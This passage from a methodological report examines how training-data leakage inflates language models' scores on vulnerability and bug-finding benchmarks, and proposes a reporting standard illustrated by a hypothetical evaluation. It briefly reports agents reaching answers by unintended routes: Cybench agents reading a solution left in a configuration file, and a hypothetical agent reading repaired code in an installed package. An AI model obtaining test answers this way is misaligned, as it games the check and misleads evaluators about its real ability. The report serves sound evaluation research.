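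*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's success rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in earlier periods than in later ones, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5 that includes zero. The paper does not treat even 8.5 points as an upper limit on the effect of contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

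### Comparing a question with its own rewrite

When there are no newer cases or clean models, an evaluator can compare a model's scores on the original questions with its scores on reworded versions, much like the renaming test for code.

Xiao and Cheng tested this on 74 small models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions widened the gap between accuracy on the original wording and accuracy on the rewrites by 18.7 percentage points, compared with a clean model. They needed the clean model as a baseline because the rewrites could be harder than the originals. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the rewrites for this reason. The original and reworded questions ranked 47 publicly released models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that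 contamination raises scores but rarely changes rankings.

A rewritten question is a poor substitute for a clean one if the model has learned the underlying problem. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on some of the questions from a benchmark. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points in the original wording and by 19 points in rewrites the models had never seen. Comparing scores on the two versions would have revealed only about six points of the inflation. A ranking based on rewrites may therefore still reflect most of the leakage, which weakens Xiao and Cheng's conclusion. But Xiao and Cheng also used newly written questions as a check, and the correlation was still 0.972.

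Zhang and Stadie use rewording only to detect leakage. They use a statistic to look for forecasts that lean towards the truth but stop short of it, a typical sign of partial memory. After they corrected for overconfidence, the statistic worked on the twins, but its result on real forecasts depended on how they made the correction. It also misses perfect recall, which leaves no error to examine.

### Benchmarks with few bugs

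Bug benchmarks are a difficult setting for all of this, mainly because they are small. Suppose a model solves about half the bugs, and the evaluator compares equal numbers of older and newer ones. The power formula gives the number of cases needed on each side:

| Inflation to detect | Older bugs | Newer bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 98 | 98 |
| 10 percentage points | 392 | 392 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,568 | 1,568 |

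The six other security benchmarks that Wang and colleagues list beside CyberGym have between 40 and 200 cases in total. Even on CyberGym, their before-and-after comparison had only 88 cases newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cutoff. Based on the published counts, the smallest difference the comparison could reliably detect for that model is about ten percentage points. The model solved 11.9% of the older cases, so the comparison would have reliably detected leakage only if memory had supplied most of those successes. For GPT-4.1, which scored 9.7%, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about six or seven points. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference, but with so little power, that is weak evidence that leakage had little effect.

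Detecting a jump in the success rate at a training cutoff would be harder still. CyberGym has about 15 vulnerabilities a month, so only about 45 fall within 90 days on each side of a cutoff. At a success rate of 50%, the smallest jump it could reliably detect would be about 30 points. Each bug also has several publication dates, so it may not fall clearly on one side of the cutoff. Contest problems suit the method better because each has a single date and hundreds fall near any cutoff.

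*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) concludes that success is not sensitive to the cutoff, but its comparison is too small to support this. Its agent reproduced 48.3% of Linux kernel bugs from before the cutoff and 45.2% of later ones at one effort setting, and 58.6% and 52.4% at a higher setting. These percentages fit a split of 58 older and 42 newer bugs, for which the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 28 points. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) is more cautious. It reports no before-and-after rate because its 16 pairings of agent and task from after the cutoffs involved only three different CVEs.

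Running the same bugs again does not solve the problem. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, count all attempts on one item as a single case and estimate the smallest detectable share of exposed items as

smallest share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m),

where m is the number of items and e is the difference between average results on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. *HoF-Bench* has 95 CVEs. If a model would honestly find 30% of them and memory made success certain, e would be about 1.5, and the smallest detectable share would be about 17%. That much exposure would already add 12 points to the score. The real limit is probably worse, because the calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the honest success rate exactly. Shihab and colleagues also found the formula unreliable for small samples.

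For most bug benchmarks, then, an evaluator can't estimate the inflation but can calculate how much it would matter. Rearranging the success-or-failure formula gives

honest score = (observed score − w) / (1 − w),

if w is the same for every bug. An observed score of 50% would mean an honest score of 44% if w were 0.1, and 33% if it were 0.25.

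## A standard for running and reporting the evaluation

Researchers have written checklists that cover parts of a retrospective evaluation. The older ones are designed for evaluators who train the model themselves and can therefore choose its training data. The newer ones cover finished language models but include little about when each answer became public or what the task reveals about the answer. The standard proposed below combines their rules with the procedures from earlier sections. No organisation has adopted or tested it.

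### Rules for classifiers

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for testing programs that classify Android apps as malicious or harmless:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must date from the same period.
- The share of malicious apps in the test must be close to the real share, which they put at about 10%.

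*TESSERACT* tested two published malware classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. With 10% malware, training only on apps older than the test apps lowered the F1 score from 0.91 to 0.58 for one classifier and from 0.83 to 0.32 for the other. An unrealistic share of malware could hide this drop completely. The second classifier scored 0.96 when malware made up 90% of both the training and the test apps, even though the time order was still correct. Malware and harmless apps should also come from the same period, because if the harmless apps are newer, a classifier can tell them apart by recognising functions that Android added later. The extended version of the paper (2024) recommends the same checks wherever security data change over time.

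Two of these rules apply directly to bug benchmarks. Clean code should be about as old as the buggy code, and a test in which half the files contain a bug can't show how precise a scanner would be in practice. The rule about training data is harder to apply because it assumes that the evaluator controls the data and that each item has a single date.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. It also checks 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four claimed that complex machine-learning models beat older statistical ones, and only those four had errors. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth.

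Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question information sheet to address leakage. A researcher has to argue that the training and test data are separate, that the model uses only legitimate information, and that the test cases represent the population the claim is about. The second requirement suits retrospective benchmarks well, since an evaluator would have to justify every hint given to the model. But a researcher who has never seen a commercial model's training data can't show that it is separate from the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that nobody can verify a completed sheet without the code and data, and that wrong answers may falsely reassure reviewers.

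*REFORMS* (2023), a broader checklist for research that uses machine learning, is meant to supplement each field's own rules. Such rules may not exist for tests of language models in security. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) found no reporting standard for these tests, though it does not claim an exhaustive search.

### Rules for language models

*Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, is the most detailed survey of mistakes in this area. Presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, it covers 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that used language models for security or studied the models' own security. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. In the table, a paper counts as affected if the pitfall was present, partly present or likely.

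| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the model | 62 | 0 |
| Leakage through training data | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions about models that were not tested | 34 | 5 |
| Input cut off to fit the model's limit | 24 | 10 |
| Inadequate or unvaried prompts | 23 | 5 |
| Reliance on irrelevant features | 22 | 2 |
| Unchecked training data from the internet | 20 | 0 |
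| Unchecked labels from a language model | 15 | 9 |
| Training on text that models generated | 10 | 0 |

Every paper that Evertz and colleagues reviewed had at least one pitfall. Of the 47 cases of leakage, 27 were rated only "likely", usually because the test data had been public before the model's cutoff. The most common pitfall, not stating the exact model version, is also the easiest to avoid. The version matters because recall ranged from 41% to 82% when they ran the same hate-speech test on three versions of GPT-4.

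To deal with leakage, Evertz and colleagues advise using cases from after the cutoff if possible, and otherwise comparing older with newer cases or probing the model's memory. They say that a significant drop in performance after the cutoff may indicate the absence of leakage, but presumably they meant its presence. Recency could also cause such a drop. In their own probe, they gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul, a vulnerability dataset. No model completed any of them, which they call strong evidence that leakage is unlikely. The evidence is weaker than that, because a model may remember what a fix changed without being able to reproduce the text.

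*BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) found that inflation in vulnerability tests disappeared on records that did not overlap with the training data. But one of the method's two layers requires access to the training data, which outside evaluators don't have.

Ganhotra proposes a rule for publishing scores, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, what they did to limit leakage, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and how much uncertainty remains. If some cases are cleaner than the rest, it should include a second score for those. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the findings of its two SWE-bench audits but not its verdict on each task. The proposal comes closest to what retrospective benchmarks need, but it leaves open which leakage checks are sufficient and how to date the cases.

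Current reporting falls well short of this standard. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and none disclosed what the runs cost. A single reader assigned the scores, which measure only disclosure, so a paper on a badly designed benchmark could still score 1.

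The most developed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report should state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluators chose these thresholds before the test. It should also give the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the uncertainty. Most of this would suit bug benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be fairly simple to extend to cybersecurity. But their summary checklist has no item on whether the questions could have been in the model's training data.

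Official guidance is still at an early stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

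### Three grades of claim

The proposed standard starts with the claim, because the claim determines what the test must contain. Claims about finding bugs fall into three grades.

| Claim | What the test requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can recognise when shown | The task supplies the file or function, and the model also examines the patched version | AISLE's second test on the FreeBSD function |
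| Can find in a whole repository | The task gives no hint about location or type, and every finding counts | Priyanshu and colleagues' test comes close but gives the type of weakness |
| Can find what nobody has found | The maintainers confirm a bug in current code, and a search finds no earlier public trace | Anthropic's search of OpenBSD |

*HoF-Bench* gives the model the right files, so its results belong in the first row even though the programs are large. CyberGym's standard task gives the agent a description of the bug at the start, so it supports a claim about reproducing reported bugs rather than any of these claims.

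Each claim should also carry one of three leakage labels. "Clean" means every case became public after the model's release. "Corrected" means the evaluator has estimated how much leakage inflated the whole score and subtracted that amount. "Undetermined" means neither applies. A model might therefore have a clean result for recognising bugs and an undetermined one for finding them in repositories.

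### The proposed standard

#### Before the run

The evaluator should record the following choices, with a date, before seeing any scores:

1. The grade of the claim, and the result that would count against it.
2. The rule for selecting cases, and a list of the cases it excluded.
3. The earliest plausible public trace of each answer, with a link to the evidence.
4. The exact version, stated cutoff and release date of each model, and any buffer.
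5. Everything the task reveals about the answer, including the fact that there is a bug.
6. The tools, network access, spending limit and number of runs.
7. The rule for matching reports to bugs, and the treatment of unmatched reports and failed runs.
8. The main score, the method for estimating inflation, and the smallest difference it could reliably detect.

An evaluator who chooses the buffer or matching rule after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the preferred answer, perhaps without meaning to. Calculating the smallest detectable difference in advance also shows whether there are enough clean cases to support a conclusion.

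A trial run should check that the agent can't reach the answers. In one case NIST describes, agents taking Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

#### During the run

The evaluator should save every transcript, including those from crashed runs, with the commands, network requests, costs and dates. If the model can search, the log should include a copy of each page as the model received it. A saved image of the test machine lets others check which files the model could access.

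Someone then has to audit the logs, and the audit has its own error rate. In *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting framework, a language model checked 10,000 search results that had passed a date filter and labelled 137 (1.37%) as leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. The paper rightly states that this does not prove the model caught every leak. Finding none in 1,000 is compatible with leaks in up to about 0.3% of the unflagged results, or about 30 more in total. The share of forecasts affected can also be much higher than the share of results that leak. If each forecast drew on 50 results and leaks occurred independently at the 1.37% rate, about half of the forecasts would include at least one. An audit should therefore report both shares.

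#### What to publish

The most useful publication is a file with one record per case. Here is an example for the image-library bug from the section on dates, tested on a model with a cutoff of 31 January 2026 and a release date of 15 April 2026:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First public trace | 20 February 2026, fix in the public code |
| Group | Uncertain (20 days after the cutoff, 54 days before release) |
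| Hints | The repository contains at least one bug |
| Tools | Terminal and debugger, no network |
| Runs | Found in 1 of 3 |
| Other findings | Five: four false, one unchecked |
| Patched version | Repaired bug not reported |
| Transcript audit | No lookup and no sign of recall |

A reader who disagrees with a date or a match can change that entry and recalculate the score. The report should give the false alarms, the cost of all runs and reviews, and separate scores for exposed, uncertain and clean cases. If it estimates how much leakage inflated the score, it should also give the estimate's interval and main assumption, for example that a comparison model's performance would have changed by the same amount.

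*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* recommends correcting the score only with an estimate that covers all the exposed cases, so a jump at the cutoff should be reported separately. If no such estimate is possible, the report should include that fact.

### From 104 matches to one claim

A hypothetical evaluation shows how the standard works. In November 2026, an evaluator tests an agent that uses the model from the example above on 200 documented bugs from 40 open-source projects. The claim is about whole repositories, so the agent gets no hint about a bug's location or type. For each bug, the agent runs three times on the whole repository as it stood before the fix. The bug counts as found if at least one run reports its correct cause.

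A judge model accepts a match for 104 bugs, a raw score of 52%. Engineers reject seven of these because the agent's report gives the wrong cause. In three more cases, the transcripts show that the agent read a repaired copy of the code in an installed package. When the evaluator removes the package and repeats those runs, the agent fails to find the three bugs, so 94 matches remain.

| Group | Found | Score | 95% confidence interval |
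|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 70 of 140 | 50% | 42% to 58% |
| Uncertain | 11 of 24 | 46% | 28% to 65% |
| Clean | 13 of 36 | 36% | 22% to 52% |
| All | 94 of 200 | 47% | 40% to 54% |

These intervals treat the bugs as independent, but bugs in the same project may be easy or hard for the same reasons. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 cases for a claim about new people. The effect is milder if results within a project are only weakly related. For equal groups of m bugs whose results have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of

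1 + (m − 1) × r.

With five bugs per project and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. The 200 bugs then carry as much information as 143 independent ones, and the interval for the overall score widens to about 39% to 55%. NIST has tested statistical models that also estimate each item's difficulty and can make better use of the same data.

#### The gap between old and new bugs

The agent's detection rate was 14 percentage points higher for the exposed bugs than for the clean ones. Some of this gap comes from the mix of programming languages, because C bugs were harder to find and more common in the clean group.

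| | C | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 20 of 56 (36%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |
| Clean | 6 of 22 (27%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |

If the exposed group had contained the same proportion of C bugs as the clean group, its score would have been 45% rather than 50%. The remaining gap of nine points, with an interval from −9 to 26, could be due to leakage, recency, chance or other differences in difficulty.

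Before the run, the evaluator calculated that the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. The comparison therefore can't show whether leakage added nothing to the exposed score or accounted for a large part of it. Collecting more new bugs would help, but with 140 exposed bugs, even an unlimited number of clean ones would leave the smallest detectable gap at about 12 points.

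The clean score still stands by itself, since it needs no correction for memorised answers. It is imprecise, but its interval shows how imprecise.

#### The other findings

After duplicates were merged, the agent had 1,410 findings, or 15 for each documented bug it found. Engineers examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,316 findings that matched no documented bug, and judged 12 to be real. If that rate holds for all the unmatched findings, about 18% of everything the agent reported was real, with an interval from 13% to 25%. On the patched versions, the agent still reported the repaired bug in 19 of the 94 cases.

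Nine of the 12 real bugs were quietly fixed in later versions, so the agent may have known those fixes from training. The other three are still in the current code, and the maintainers confirm that they are new. These three support the claim that the agent can find bugs nobody had found, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody knows how many undiscovered bugs the projects contain.

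The 600 runs cost $4,800. Spending half an hour reviewing each finding, at $100 an hour, would cost another $70,500, bringing the total to about $800 per documented bug found.

The evaluator's summary could read:

> Searching whole repositories without hints or network access, the agent found 13 of the 36 bugs that became public after the model's release (36%, interval 22% to 52%). It found 94 of all 200 bugs (47%), but the effect of leakage on this figure is unknown. About 18% of its findings were real. It also found three previously unknown bugs.

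The headline score has fallen from 52% to 36%. Of those 16 points, only five come from correcting errors, and the other 11 come from basing the score on clean cases, which may also have been harder.

### What the rules cost

Clean cases don't stay clean for long, because newer models are trained on later data. Suppose the developer of this model releases a successor in December whose training data run to the end of September 2026. If the 36 clean bugs became public at an even rate between mid-April and the end of October, about 30 of them are exposed for the successor and the rest are uncertain. The evaluator has to start a new collection, which will be small for months. An evaluator who kept the old model's transcripts at least doesn't have to rerun it on cases that both models have attempted.

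Secret test cases stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't check them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that keeps its test data away from developers. It starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so it does not yet cover software bugs. Developers' private benchmarks are harder to trust than a public body's because developers have their own models to promote. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without saying what the benchmark contained or how anyone had vetted it.

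McCaslin and colleagues' solution for sensitive details could also work here. An independent body would inspect the secret cases and state in the report what it had checked. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the case list before the run, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. When the cases expire, the evaluator can release them, and readers can confirm that none were dropped. Until then, the fingerprint would not show that the answers were right. Secrecy also depends on the model's provider, which receives the cases whenever the evaluator runs the model on the provider's servers.

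Strict rules may make a model look safer than it is, which is their most serious drawback. An attacker can give an agent web access, run it hundreds of times and direct it to one file after another. A model that has memorised a published vulnerability can also help someone attack the many organisations that are slow to install patches. Removing such cases makes sense when measuring how well a model discovers bugs, but it leaves out part of the danger.

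Safety decisions therefore need a separate, easy test. McCaslin and colleagues explain that a poor result on an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. For a bug benchmark, evaluators would make the test easy by naming the file that contains the bug, allowing many runs and the best available tools, switching off the model's safeguards, and keeping cases the model may have seen in training. If the agent still finds few bugs, leakage can't explain the low score, and a stricter test would be unlikely to reveal more skill.

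The decision should be based on the upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose the developer had decided in advance that a rate below 30% would rule out a dangerous level of skill. With only 36 cases, the upper end stays below 30% only if the agent finds five or fewer (14%). The agent in the example found 13 even under strict conditions, so the evaluation can't rule the capability out. Suppose the evaluator then names the right file and allows 20 runs, and the agent finds 27 of the 36. This shows what the agent might do for someone who has the resources to search every file, though not that it could find those bugs unaided.

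A generous estimate can also do harm if a developer treats it as a measure of ordinary ability, because it could lead to restrictions that keep a useful tool from people defending their own software. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to release. Publishing the strict and generous scores side by side, with the conditions for each, makes it harder to use one in place of the other.
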